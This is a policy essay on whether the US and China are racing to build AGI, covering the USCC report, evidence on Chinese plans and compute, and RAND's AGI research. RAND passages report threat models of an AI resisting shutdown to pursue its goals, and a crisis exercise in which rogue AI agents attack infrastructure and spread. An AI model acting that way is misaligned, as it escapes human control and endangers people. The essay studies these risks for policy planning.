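Jacob Helberg, another commissioner, went further and stated the assumption as fact. "China is racing towards AGI", he told Reuters when the report came out, adding that it was critical to take the Chinese extremely seriously. He also said that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power. USCC's *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition* (2024), the transcript of the February 2024 hearing on which the technology chapter draws, includes an opening statement by Helberg. He was also a senior adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which sells data and AI software to the military. Palantir could expect business from a large government AI program,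 but according to Kuiken, the proposal was his own.

### Twenty-six pages on Chinese AI

Garrison Lovely, a freelance journalist who covers AI, objected on the day of publication that nothing in the report supported Helberg's claim. He wrote that AGI came up only in the passages recommending that the United States race to build it. Indeed, the term AGI does not appear in the technology chapter's 26-page section on AI.

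In those pages the commissioners described China as a country that badly wants to lead in AI but is mostly behind. As evidence of that ambition, they cited the 2017 national plan, as NSCAI had, and the 2024 "AI+" initiative, with which the Chinese premier wanted to spread digital technology through the economy. They also reviewed a sample of almost 2,000 Chinese military contracts from 2020, of which 119 concerned AI. The largest share of those went to autonomous vehicles, followed by intelligence and surveillance systems. Buying drones and image-recognition software is normal for a modern military and is very little evidence that China is pursuing AGI.

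The comparison of strength mostly favors the United States.

| Part of the contest | What USCC reported in 2024 |
| --- | --- |
| Advanced chips | Chinese makers about five years behind in volume production, and unlikely to catch up at scale with current technology |
| Computing power | An American lead, which export controls help to preserve |
| AI models | Chinese companies one to two years behind by industry estimates, though close to GPT-4 on some measures by June 2024 |
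| Top 2% of researchers | 57% worked in the United States in 2022 and 12% in China, against 65% and under 3% in 2019 |
| Spreading AI through the economy | China struggling to adopt AI at scale |

The commissioners thought that censorship might slow China further. Before releasing a chatbot, a Chinese company had to test it on 20,000 to 70,000 questions and submit thousands of questions that the chatbot would refuse to answer. About half of those concerned political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party.

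This is reasonable evidence of serious competition in AI, but weak support for a crash program, because a country that is ahead in most of the ingredients has time to be careful. Supporters could reply that the lead was shrinking, as the figures on researchers show. DeepSeek's models strengthened that reply in January 2025, but they were evidence of Chinese capacity, and the commission had collected almost no evidence of Chinese intentions.

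The chapter's findings also suggest different policies. The commissioners described two ways Chinese companies were getting American AI. Some rented restricted chips over the internet. For example, the voice-recognition company iFlytek, which Washington had blacklisted in 2019, was renting access to Nvidia's A100. Others built on open models, which anyone can download and adapt, and the commissioners quoted a report that Chinese companies relied almost entirely on American ones. None of the six recommendations at the front of the chapter deals with either problem.

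The commissioners wrote that whichever country leads in key technologies, "particularly those with first mover advantages", will tip the balance of power in its favor. They applied this to batteries and biotechnology as well as AI. Being first in batteries has brought China a large market and left American carmakers dependent on China, and both effects built up over more than a decade. The commissioners offered no argument that reaching AGI first would bring a decisive strategic advantage, which would be a much larger and more sudden effect.

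### A muddled definition and some errors

Lovely also doubted that the commission understood AI well enough to make the request. The commission defined AGI as systems that are "as good as or better than" humans across all cognitive domains and that "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". A system that equals the best living mathematician meets the first half of this definition but not the second, which is close to what others call superintelligence. Congress would need to know which kind of system it was paying for, since companies might build the first kind years before the second.

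He also listed technical mistakes, which do appear in the chapter. The commissioners credited OpenAI with a model called "ChatGPT-3", which never existed. The ChatGPT chatbot first ran on a model called GPT-3.5. They also called OpenAI, a company, "a closed model", and made the meaningless claim that generative AI can "transmit algorithms into text, images, audio, video, and code".

Lovely also made small mistakes. He said that "ChatGPT-3" appeared several times, but the AI section uses it once. He also said the whole report had 344 endnotes, but the technology chapter alone has more than 600.

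A critic who shared Lovely's fear of a race replied that these errors were irrelevant, because a person can get the product names wrong and still see that AGI would matter enormously if it were close, as many experts believed. The critic also thought Lovely had relied too much on China's 2017 plan, since opinions about AI had changed almost everywhere since then and a decision to race might be recent and private. Lovely answered that a commission asking for a militarized race could at least have found a reader who knew that ChatGPT-3 was not a real product. He also took the commission's failure to produce evidence that China was racing as a sign that it might not be.

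The reply is right about the product names. A commission of trade and defense specialists can get them wrong and still be right about strategy, and the recommendation doesn't depend on them. But the reply doesn't resolve the problem with the definition, which determines what the money is for, or supply the missing evidence about China. Lovely's inference is also a little too strong. The commission's silence would be meaningful evidence if it had looked hard for a Chinese AGI program, but its AI section never uses the term "AGI", which suggests that it hadn't looked.

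Lovely compared the episode to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians claimed that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States. Better intelligence later showed that the Soviets had four intercontinental missiles and the Americans dozens, but by then the claim had helped justify a large build-up. The comparison fits Helberg's statement to Reuters better than it fits the chapter, where the commissioners said fairly plainly that the United States was ahead.

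### Could such a project be secured?

USCC left open how the project would work. Gladstone AI, a small consulting firm run by the brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris, took up that question in *America's Superintelligence Project*, published in April 2025. The firm had earlier written a report for the State Department on the dangers of advanced AI. For the new report, the Harrises interviewed more than 100 people, including AI researchers, intelligence professionals and former special forces soldiers, about how the United States could build superintelligence and stop China from stealing or sabotaging it.

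The Harrises concluded that existing sites were not secure enough. They judged that a fairly cheap attack on the right equipment could put an AI data center out of action for months, partly because replacement parts are slow to arrive and many come from China. They also judged that the leading laboratories could not keep a determined intelligence service away from their models. Builders can't easily add such protection to a finished site, so they would have to design it in from the start.

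People who have broken into guarded buildings for a living know things that no public document contains. But they may also be inclined to think that any building is easy to break into, and readers cannot check what unnamed sources said. The dependence on Chinese parts is easier to confirm. The USCC had itself reported that American utilities kept buying large Chinese transformers, more than 125 since 2020.

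Gladstone did not endorse a national project. The Harrises doubted that anyone yet knew how to control a superintelligent system, and worried about the power a secret program would give the few people running it. They treated loss of control as a problem the project would have to solve, whereas Kuiken had been content to discuss it along the way.

Acting on their security findings would slow a project down, because hardened sites and a supply chain without Chinese parts take longer to build. If the government skipped both to start quickly, it might spend heavily on models that China could copy. The paper that Schmidt signed in March 2025 went further on the danger of sabotage, arguing that an open bid for superintelligence would provoke it.

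### From AGI to factories

USCC again proposed technology races in its next annual report, in November 2025. In the best-known proposal, the commissioners asked Congress to adopt "Quantum First", a national goal of reaching a useful advantage in quantum computing by 2030. Quantum computers exploit the physics of very small particles and might one day break the codes that protect military and banking secrets.

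Quantum First is more specific than the request for AGI because it sets a date and names the fields in which the advantage should appear, including codebreaking. The date is ambitious, since Edward Parker of RAND had told the commission in 2024 that uses such as codebreaking were unlikely before 2030.

Denial was prominent in 2025 as well. USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission’s 2025 Recommendations* (2025) begins by recommending a new agency for economic pressure. It would combine the offices that run export controls at the Commerce Department and sanctions at the Treasury with a State Department office that helps other countries with export controls. The commissioners justified the proposal by saying that China was persistently and systematically evading American restrictions. The list follows the order of the report's chapters, so, unlike AGI's first place in 2024, the agency's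 first place does not indicate its importance.

In March 2026, the commission's staff moved further from the idea of a single finish line. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a research paper, describes how China's open AI models strengthen its manufacturing. A factory can download an open model and run it on modest hardware, for example to inspect parts or schedule machines. This produces data that no competitor has about real industrial work. Companies can use the data to build better systems, which more factories then adopt, producing more data.

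The staff's main point was that "even successful controls on training compute" might not stop China from building an AI advantage on its physical economy, because a country that gains its advantage by using models in factories needs far fewer advanced chips.

In 2024 the commissioners reported that China struggled to adopt AI at scale, and they worried about open models because Chinese companies were borrowing American ones. Sixteen months later the staff treated adoption as a Chinese strength and China's own open models as the means to it. The change is reasonable, since Chinese companies had released much better models in the meantime. It is less clear how far the loop extends, because data from a production line should improve robots and quality control but may do little for the general reasoning that AGI requires.

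*Two Loops* repeats the commission's 2024 definition of AGI in a glossary, but the danger it describes does not depend on anyone building AGI. If the staff are right, the United States could win a race to AGI in the laboratory and still lose ground in manufacturing, which a Manhattan Project would not prevent. This tempers the race framing, though the paper's picture of China is no less alarming than the one from 2024. It is only a staff working paper, and the twelve commissioners have not withdrawn their request for a program to race to AGI. Their next annual report is due by December 2026.

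## Is China racing to build AGI? What the evidence shows

When Jacob Helberg told Reuters in 2024 that China was racing towards AGI, his commission had published almost nothing to support the claim. Since then, China has released a new Five-Year Plan and two more years of models. On the public evidence, several Chinese companies want to build AGI. The Chinese government has shown some interest, but cares much more about spreading AI through the economy. China is also short of the compute it would probably need to build AGI first.

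### The companies

Transformer reports that the chief executives of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to pursue AGI. In DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a collection of comments by specialists, the writer Johanna Costigan uses the example of DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng to show that Beijing lets companies talk about AGI as long as chasing it does not become China's only approach to AI.

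Chinese models are not far behind American ones. In May 2026 Edwards and Emberson of Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress, estimated that open models were about four months behind the best closed ones (*Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*). This is a rough guide to the gap between the countries, because the leading American models are closed and many of the best open ones are Chinese. In 2024 USCC had reported industry estimates of one to two years. The actual gap could be longer than four months, because an American laboratory may use a model internally for months before releasing it, or shorter, because a Chinese company may keep its best model closed.

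A gap of four months mainly shows that Chinese developers are good at following, though it would worry anyone who, like Aschenbrenner, wants a two-year lead. Repeating something a competitor has shown to be possible takes fewer resources than discovering it, so a company could stay four months behind for years without having the means to make such advances first.

Most Chinese developers appear to lack the money to race for AGI. Transformer contrasts the roughly $2 billion that Zhipu raised, including its stock market listing, with the $13 billion that Microsoft alone invested in OpenAI. The comparison somewhat overstates the American advantage, since Alibaba, unlike Zhipu, has a large business to pay for its research. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Transformer that American companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers to create AGI, while Chinese developers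 compete on "efficiency, adoption, and physical integration".

### What the government has asked for

Beijing's intentions are harder to judge than those of a chief executive who gives interviews, because the main public evidence is a series of planning documents. The OECD's *National New Generation AI Plan* summarizes the 2017 plan. The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025) is available in English, and Euclera has translated the 15th Five-Year Plan.

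| Document | Main goals for AI | AGI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New Generation AI Development Plan, July 2017 | Level with competitors by 2020, world-leading in some fields by 2025, the primary center of AI innovation by 2030 | A disputed reference to "general" AI in the definition of the field |
| "AI+" initiative, August 2025 | Smart devices and AI agents to pass 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030 | No mention, according to Transformer |
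| 15th Five-Year Plan, March 2026 | AI throughout the economy, and self-reliance in chips and software | "Actively exploring pathways towards general AI" |
| Government work report, March 2026 | Carrying out AI+ and leading in open-source models | No mention, according to Costigan |

The numerical targets in AI+ all measure use. A government that expected AGI to decide the balance of power within five years would probably not measure its progress by how many people have smart devices. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Transformer that the Communist Party has long asked what AI can do for its economic, political and social goals, and still thinks of the technology "in a very instrumental way". China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. All three shifted power between countries, but none gave lasting dominance to the country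 that had it first.

The Five-Year Plan is the best evidence that AGI has moved up the agenda, but it is not strong evidence. The plan mentions AGI at the end of a sentence encouraging work on AI agents, robots and other technologies. *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, a post on the forum LessWrong, complained that the 140-page document gave such an important invention less than half a sentence, and suggested that the planners did not understand it. A reply took the mention more seriously, because a five-year plan's priorities usually affect which officials are promoted.

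For chips, the planners call for "unconventional measures" to achieve "decisive breakthroughs". "Exploring pathways" is a much weaker instruction, and an official who wanted to please Beijing would learn from the plan that chips are urgent and AGI is worth some research. Costigan calls the half-sentence the closest the plan comes to mentioning AGI. Euclera's translation contains one other candidate, an instruction to "build a brain-inspired general intelligence system". "Build" is a stronger verb, but the item is in a list on brain science, alongside treatments for brain diseases, and has no budget or date.

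#### What "general" means

The Chinese term in the plan, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence". Costigan points out that it describes a system's range of uses, whereas Americans usually define AGI by comparing the system with a human mind. A planner who uses the Chinese term may mean a model that can work in a hospital and a factory, rather than one that outperforms every scientist.

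The 2017 plan is ambiguous in the same way. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* cites the plan's reference to "data-driven general artificial intelligence" as evidence that AGI was part of the project from the start. Others read the phrase as meaning general-purpose AI. Translation can't settle the question, because Chinese researchers who do want human-level AI use the same term. It even appears in the Chinese name of the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI).

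#### Two Beijing institutes

BIGAI and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) are the best evidence that state-supported Chinese institutions are seeking AGI, and SCSP relied on them when it compared China with the United States. BAAI does basic research and trains researchers, while BIGAI draws on cognitive science and neuroscience.

Zhu Songchun, who leads BIGAI, doubts that AGI will come from training ever-larger language models. He and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest honor in computer science, think AGI must be embodied, meaning able to act in the physical world. So BIGAI is pursuing AGI, but not by the method American analysts have in mind when they count chips and expect AGI within a few years. His institute is not much of a competitor unless he is right about the method, in which case the Americans may be spending their money on the wrong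 approach. SCSP was right that the two institutes want AGI, but their existence is little evidence of what China's leaders have decided to do.

### The case that Beijing is racing

The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute that studies China, makes the most direct case that China is racing to build AGI. It compares policy documents with what companies do, and concludes that Beijing is "fusing" AGI and adoption into a single state-directed project rather than choosing between them. In its view, analysts who cite AI+ as proof that China is not racing have misunderstood the policy, because wide use of AI funds frontier research and supplies it with data.

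This is a good objection to treating adoption and AGI as alternatives. Companies that sell chatbots to pay for research do both, and USCC's staff described a similar loop between factories and models. The claim that AGI is "central" to China's strategy is less convincing, because the strategy's main implementing document leaves it out. And if the aim is broad technological strength, reaching AGI first would not decide the contest.

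Other specialists doubt that Beijing sees AI as just another useful technology. In *China's next five-year bet on AI*, published by the German institute MERICS, Arcesati writes that Beijing sees AI as unlike any other general-purpose technology, and describes an "all-in embrace" that may not succeed. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute counted 52 mentions of AI in the new Five-Year Plan, against six in the previous one. He also noted the plan's military metaphors, such as storming "heavily fortified positions", and thought it was strikingly similar to the American AI Action Plan in treating AI as crucial to strategic competition.

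The rise from six to 52 mentions of AI is too large to dismiss, although the previous plan predates ChatGPT, after which mentions rose almost everywhere. The metaphors are weaker evidence, since Chinese officials used similar language for their campaign against rural poverty. Neither is much evidence about AGI. A reader could accept everything Arcesati and Chorzempa write and conclude only that China badly wants to lead in AI, which few of the skeptics deny.

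Much of the disagreement arises because people use "race" to mean different things. The historian Niall Ferguson, for example, described two "barely controlled AI races" in a 2026 Hoover Institution paper, one among companies and one between superpowers. He may well be right about both, even if the Chinese state is not trying to reach AGI first.

### Does China have the compute?

A state that wanted to reach AGI quickly by training very large models would need to concentrate many advanced chips in a few places. Transformer reports that the Chinese government has made no concerted move to do this. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China writes in the DigiChina collection that local governments rushed to build data centers, often without enough demand or power, and that many organizations run their own small ones. She cites figures from a Chinese state-backed institute showing that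 about 28% of Chinese organizations' computing uses the cloud, compared with roughly 60% in the United States. As a result, scattered sites compete for the same limited supply of AI chips.

Beijing's answer is a national network that sends computing work to data centers with spare capacity. This helps a hospital or small company run a model, but it is much less useful for training a frontier model. The chips in a training run must exchange data constantly, and slow links between distant cities would leave many of them idle.

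China's lack of centralized compute is good evidence against a state-run Manhattan Project, but it isn't evidence against a race run by companies. The US government hasn't centralized compute either, and American companies built the largest clusters with private money. Alibaba could do something similar if it could get the chips, and it has shipped hundreds of thousands of its own AI chips, according to Charles Sun of the Yale School of Management.

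Beijing also seems to want to keep the option of racing open. The State Council's AI+ initiative called for faster breakthroughs in "ultra-large-scale" computing cluster technology, and seven months later the Five-Year Plan called for feasibility studies on building such clusters. These studies don't commit the government to building one, and a large cluster would also be useful for ordinary commercial models. But if Beijing decides to race, it would probably start with one of these clusters, and building one would be much better evidence of a race than more slogans.

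The shortage of chips may also partly explain why China focuses on adopting AI, which makes that focus less reassuring than some accounts suggest. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy on AI safety, told Transformer that adoption suits a country with strong industry, plenty of specialized data and many mid-level engineers. She argued that Chinese laboratories would be unwise to rely entirely on scale because they have fewer advanced chips and less capital. Chan likewise attributes their priorities partly to industry constraints and partly to government policy.

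If they are right, some of China's restraint comes from a shortage of chips and might not last if supply improves. Chinese factories could produce more, or China could buy more from Nvidia, which the US government has allowed to sell H200 chips there under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take those sales as a sign that the United States has not consistently behaved like a country in a race. The skeptics' account will look stronger if Chinese companies use the extra chips mainly to serve customers, and weaker if they put them into a few enormous training runs.

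### Could China be racing in secret?

China's public plans are a poor guide to whether it has a secret AGI program. If China's leaders had decided last year to build AGI, they would have good reasons not to announce it, since an announcement might bring tighter export controls or sabotage. The published plans would still cover smart homes and elderly care. Michael Kuiken had this kind of hidden progress in mind when he urged the USCC to assume that China might be further ahead than it looked.

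This is a reasonable caution about documents, but a large AGI program would leave other traces. It would need enough chips, electricity and buildings that suppliers could notice and satellite images could show it, and it would take well-known researchers away from their usual work. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and guessed that the Americans were working on a bomb. Chinese AI companies are still publishing, and they give away many of their best models. Rendall and colleagues note that neither China nor the United States yet has anything like the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race.

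Some evidence does suggest a race. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites a Reuters report that China had told its AI leaders to avoid traveling to the United States for security reasons, and a Bank of China announcement of 1 trillion yuan in investment. These show that Beijing values AI and wants to protect its experts, but it could have taken both steps without believing in AGI. A government worried about losing commercial secrets would give the same travel advice.

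The evidence cannot rule out a small secret program, or a decision that Chinese leaders have made but not yet acted on. It counts more heavily against an already large crash program.

### The "dangerous fiction"

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies the risks of advanced AI, has made the fullest argument that the race is an American invention. He and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, set out part of it in *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence*, a 2025 essay for The Wire China. They reported that most of Beijing's influential advisers did not expect AGI soon and thought current methods promising but probably inadequate. They also wrote that China's top leaders had not made AGI a national priority, and that it was unclear whether they wanted it. They argued that the actual race was among American companies, which used the prospect of Chinese AGI to argue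 against regulation.

In later work quoted by Rendall and colleagues, Ó hÉigeartaigh goes further and concludes that the story of a race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He calls it a "dangerous fiction", partly because many of the people telling it benefit through investments or lighter regulation. Rendall and colleagues compare this with earlier cases in which groups with inside information and an interest in competition exaggerated foreign threats.

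A company's stake in a claim is a reason to check it, but doesn't make it false. The planning documents support Ó hÉigeartaigh's main point, that Beijing has not organized a national race to superintelligence. "Fiction" is too strong for the wider story, since several Chinese companies say they want AGI and the Five-Year Plan now encourages some exploration of it. The Transformer article and Ó hÉigeartaigh's own work should not count as two separate confirmations, because the article draws on a paper that its author wrote with him and Transformer's editor. The article also quotes Sheehan, Chan and Ng, who add some independent support because each studies Chinese AI separately.

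He also warns that the fictional race could become real. If Chinese leaders hear often enough that America intends to reach AGI first and use it to dominate them, they may decide they have to race too. In July 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum did not think a race to AGI was under way, but they observed that the rhetoric had already moved in that direction.

Some evidence supports parts of this process. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for "global dominance". One Chinese participant said this made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is only one remark, but it is believable because Americans who favor regulation hear the same argument about China.

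The effect of American policy on chips is better documented. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society finds the new Five-Year Plan sharper and more concerned with security than the last, which Beijing drafted before the main export controls. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect", in which American controls lead China to look for leverage, including over Taiwan. So far, though, China's clearest response has been to seek independence in chips, which is well short of trying to reach AGI first.

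The self-fulfilling argument, like Kuiken's, can also be made to fit either outcome. If China starts to race, supporters of the argument can say that America caused it, and if China doesn't, they can say that the warning came in time. Chinese leaders may also care more about American models than American speeches. A system that could do the work of thousands of engineers would give Beijing a reason to hurry even if everyone in Washington stopped using the word "race". Careful language could still help a little, particularly while Beijing is undecided, and has little downside.

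China's most recent official wording is cautious. After Trump met Xi in September 2026, the American side announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" between the two governments and said both had agreed to the term, Axios reported. China's own statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune. A government that was secretly racing might also avoid the term "super intelligence", so the name is weak evidence of Beijing's plans. The two sides are due to hold their next exchange by November.

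## RAND and its work on the geopolitics of AGI

RAND is a nonprofit research organization that does much of its work under contract to the US government. It began in 1946 as a study project for the Army Air Forces, and its analysts later developed much of the American theory of nuclear deterrence. Since December 2023 RAND has also run a program on what AGI would mean for national security. Its researchers have written at length about how a race to AGI, like the one the USCC commissioners called for, could go wrong.

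### A government contractor with private donors

RAND's federally funded centers serve the Air Force, the Army and the Office of the Secretary of Defense, among others. Analysts at these centers talk regularly with the officials who read their work. A newer think tank would need years to earn the same standing in the Pentagon.

AGI became a subject at RAND under Jason Matheny, who took over as president in July 2022. Matheny published a paper in 2007 on reducing the risk of human extinction. He later directed the intelligence agencies' advanced research office, founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown, served on NSCAI and worked on technology policy in the Biden White House. At RAND he expanded research on AI, partly with Open Philanthropy grants that drew criticism once RAND's role in Biden's AI executive order became known.

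The AGI program set out to study how the US government should respond if AGI emerges. In *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, Mitre and Predd accept AI at or above human ability as "a technically credible possibility". They think planners who assume the opposite could find themselves "intellectually bankrupt" on the day it arrives. Aschenbrenner and Michael Kuiken of the USCC reasoned from a planning assumption about what China would do. Mitre and Predd's assumption is only about what the technology might do, so it leaves open whether anyone should race.

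RAND started this work on its own initiative. According to RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*, the money comes from RAND's operating income and philanthropic gifts. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), a report on RAND's crisis exercises, lists the donors, who include Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures, Longview and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Several of these donors have long thought that advanced AI could be catastrophic. They had reason to want officials to take AGI seriously, but, unlike a cloud company, they would not profit from a government order for data centers. RAND says its donors have no influence over its findings.

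### Five problems

Mitre, the vice president in charge of RAND's global and emerging risks division, and his colleague Joel Predd published "Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems" in February 2025. On March 25, Mitre presented the argument to the cybersecurity subcommittee of the Senate Armed Services Committee in testimony of the same title (Mitre, 2025). He asked the senators what the government would do if a company announced a model able to do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1% of human programmers.

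A model like that might produce a wonder weapon, a capability that would give the first country to have it a decisive advantage. Mitre's example was a "splendid first cyber strike" that finds so many weaknesses in an enemy's networks that the enemy cannot strike back. The phrase adapts RAND strategist Herman Kahn's term for a nuclear attack that destroys all of the other side's weapons. The wonder weapon idea is close to the third premise of the race framing, but Mitre said only that AGI "might" make such a weapon possible.

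AGI might also change the balance of power more slowly, through what Mitre and Predd call systemic shifts. Better sensors and analysis could make submarines easier to find, and cheap drones could make numbers matter more than accuracy. On these shifts, Mitre told the senators that the ability to adopt a new technology has historically mattered more than making the breakthrough first. He cited *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) by the political scientist Michael Horowitz, who argued that the spread of new ways of fighting depends on how much they cost and how much a military has to reorganize to use them. Britain, for example, pioneered the aircraft carrier, but by 1941 the American and Japanese navies were using carriers better.

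If AGI follows this pattern, a country that reaches it a few months late but retrains its officers and rewrites its purchasing rules could end up ahead of the country that invented it. That weakens the case for rushing to build AGI first and supports the slower work NSCAI recommended in 2021. The history is not conclusive, because AGI, unlike aircraft carriers, might speed up its own adoption by writing the software and planning the training. It still could not build the factories overnight or make rival branches of a military agree.

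Two of the other dangers do not depend on which country is ahead. AGI could act as a "malicious mentor" and guide nonexperts through making virulent malware or another dangerous weapon. Mitre conceded that knowing how to build a weapon of mass destruction is not the same as building one, though he thought progress in related fields was making the practical part easier. AGI could also become an artificial entity that acts independently enough to count as a player in world affairs. In the extreme case, people lose control of a system that resists being switched off because it could not then pursue its goals. SCSP's memo to the president two months earlier had left this danger out.

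The remaining problem is instability caused by the race itself. Mitre said that what governments believe about AGI could become as important as the technology. If Chinese leaders wrongly thought an American laboratory was weeks away from a wonder weapon, they would have the same reason to attack as if they were right. So a country could run its own AGI program well and still provoke a war.

Mitre said that leading laboratories in the United States and China were "in hot pursuit" of AGI, which fits what Chinese companies say about themselves. He did not claim that Beijing had ordered a race.

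Mitre mostly advised preparation. In a video published with the testimony, he said officials should understand the current technology, experiment with it in military settings and plan for contingencies such as a loss of control or a Chinese lead. He also wanted them to look for "potential pathways to a wonder weapon". Defenders need to know what is possible, but a rival who learned of the search could not easily tell it from an attempt to build the weapon. Mitre seems aware of this difficulty. In a talk that June, summarized in NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), he stressed that easing one of the five problems could make another worse.

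### Rehearsing a crisis

RAND's researchers doubt that the government will deal with AGI mainly by making policy in advance. In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, Chorev and Predd (2025) observe that events often determine a president's priorities, as the September 11 attacks did for George W. Bush. RAND therefore runs "Day After AGI" exercises, in which players act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level officials who advise the president in a crisis.

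Each exercise lasts two hours and needs no preparation. Ten to sixteen people play cabinet members, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. The scenario is set 12 to 18 months ahead, in a world otherwise much like the present. The players discuss a crisis and recommend a response, then do so again after the situation has changed, usually for the worse.

Smith and colleagues describe four runs of one scenario, "Robot Insurgency", held over two months from the spring of 2025. A cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and utilities kills 26 people in Los Angeles and causes disruption across the country, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later the players learn that AI agents acting on their own carried it out. The agents have spread through networks around the world and are taking over factories, and their motives are unknown.

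Fifty people took part in the four runs. Seventeen were current or former officials, seven of them at principal level, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Everyone in the fourth group had government experience, compared with one of the twelve people in the third.

In every run the players' advice depended on whom they blamed.

| Suspected attacker | Response the players favored | Role for China |
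| --- | --- | --- |
| The Chinese government | Treat the attack as an act of war and act to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable member |
| A rogue AI agent | Lock down networks quickly, before the agent spreads | Close partner |

The players saw that they could not combine these responses, because a government that mobilized around Taiwan on the first day would find it very hard to ask Beijing for help a week later. They did find steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting military communications and critical infrastructure, isolating data centers that might be compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots.

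The players thought the government lacked the means to do most of what they wanted. It had no quick way to examine an unfamiliar AI model and trace its origin, and most of the people who could do so worked for private companies. Players wanted to switch off the riskiest machines without shutting down everything, but they did not know which machines those were or whether their makers could switch them off. They also had no list of the most vulnerable infrastructure and no plan for a rogue agent. Some wanted to understand the AI's psychology in the hope of communicating with it.

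The exercises don't measure how likely a rogue agent is, because RAND wrote one into the scenario. Fifty invited players are also too few to predict what a real cabinet would do, and Smith and colleagues say that many more runs are needed to judge which policies are best. The exercises are useful for showing how officials who expect an attack from China may mistake an accident for one, and how their response could then destroy the cooperation they need to contain the accident. USCC's assumption that China could surprise the United States at any moment would make that mistake more likely.

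RAND says it has since run hundreds of Day After simulations with policymakers, industry leaders, academics and international partners. Attendance alone doesn't show that the simulations changed anyone's decisions.

### Five essays on the race

In September 2025 RAND and Perry World House, a center for international affairs at the University of Pennsylvania, published *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of five essays. Mitre, Horowitz and Predd were among the editors. Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) disagree with one another about the value of speed and about how much AGI would change, but they broadly agree that traditional arms control would not work well for AI.

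#### Can AGI cancel nuclear deterrence?

Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, answers the claim that the first country with AGI could dominate the others. He starts from North Korea, which has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy. Before nuclear weapons, such a country could not have resisted a determined great power without a strong ally. With them, North Korea is quite safe from invasion because it might destroy a few of the invader's cities. AGI would change this only if it made possible either a first strike that destroys all of an opponent's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defense against them.

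Fearon thinks both are unlikely. A first strike would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at almost the same time, and nobody could test it beforehand. If an attacker must destroy 200 targets and has an independent 99.9% chance of destroying each, there is still about an 18% chance that at least one survives. The defender can raise that chance by using decoys, randomizing movements, or disconnecting control systems from outside networks. A perfect missile shield would not be enough either, because a desperate state could smuggle in a bomb along drug-trafficking routes.

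Some advocates reply that a superintelligence would find a way around each of these measures. Fearon compares such arguments to Calvinball, the game in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players make up the rules as they go. He adds that if AGI can do anything, nobody should race to build it, because people could not trust even their own government with it.

This is a strong reply to Aschenbrenner, who expected the country ahead in AGI to find its rival's submarines and launchers. But Fearon's argument is strongest for nuclear powers. He accepts that better targeting could help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan, which has no nuclear weapons. He also accepts that a leader might react badly to a partial improvement in a rival's first-strike ability.

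Fearon considers two items on Mitre and Predd's list, wonder weapons and systemic shifts, too unlikely to justify an intense arms race or a preventive attack. He worries more about nonexperts with biological or chemical weapons, and to some extent about instability, and says he has no considered view on artificial entities. He thinks the main danger to national security comes from terrorists, small groups and propaganda that destroys trust, and that Washington and Beijing might have a common interest in limiting at least the biological and chemical weapons.

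#### What leaders believe

Even if Fearon is right, a government could attack because it thinks he is wrong. Mueller, a RAND political scientist, examines how to prevent a strike on AI laboratories, data centers or researchers. A country can protect its facilities so that an attack would fail, threaten to retaliate, or reassure its rival that being second will be tolerable. But protection is expensive and has to come first, threats work badly against sabotage that nobody can trace, and a country that is visibly racing will find it hard to reassure its rival.

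These approaches can also conflict. A country cannot harden its data centers against attack if it leaves them exposed to show that it has no plans for domination. Mueller prefers measures that avoid this conflict, such as better ways of identifying an attacker and spare capacity that threatens nobody.

Mueller also points out that China may not want to stop American progress. Its leaders might be content to follow quickly, steal what they can and put the technology to better use, which is consistent with the emphasis on adoption in Beijing's published plans. He advises American officials not to oversell the military power of AGI while the United States is ahead. He expects this to be difficult, because companies seeking investment have reasons to exaggerate it and get more attention than the government does.

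#### Is a faster race safer?

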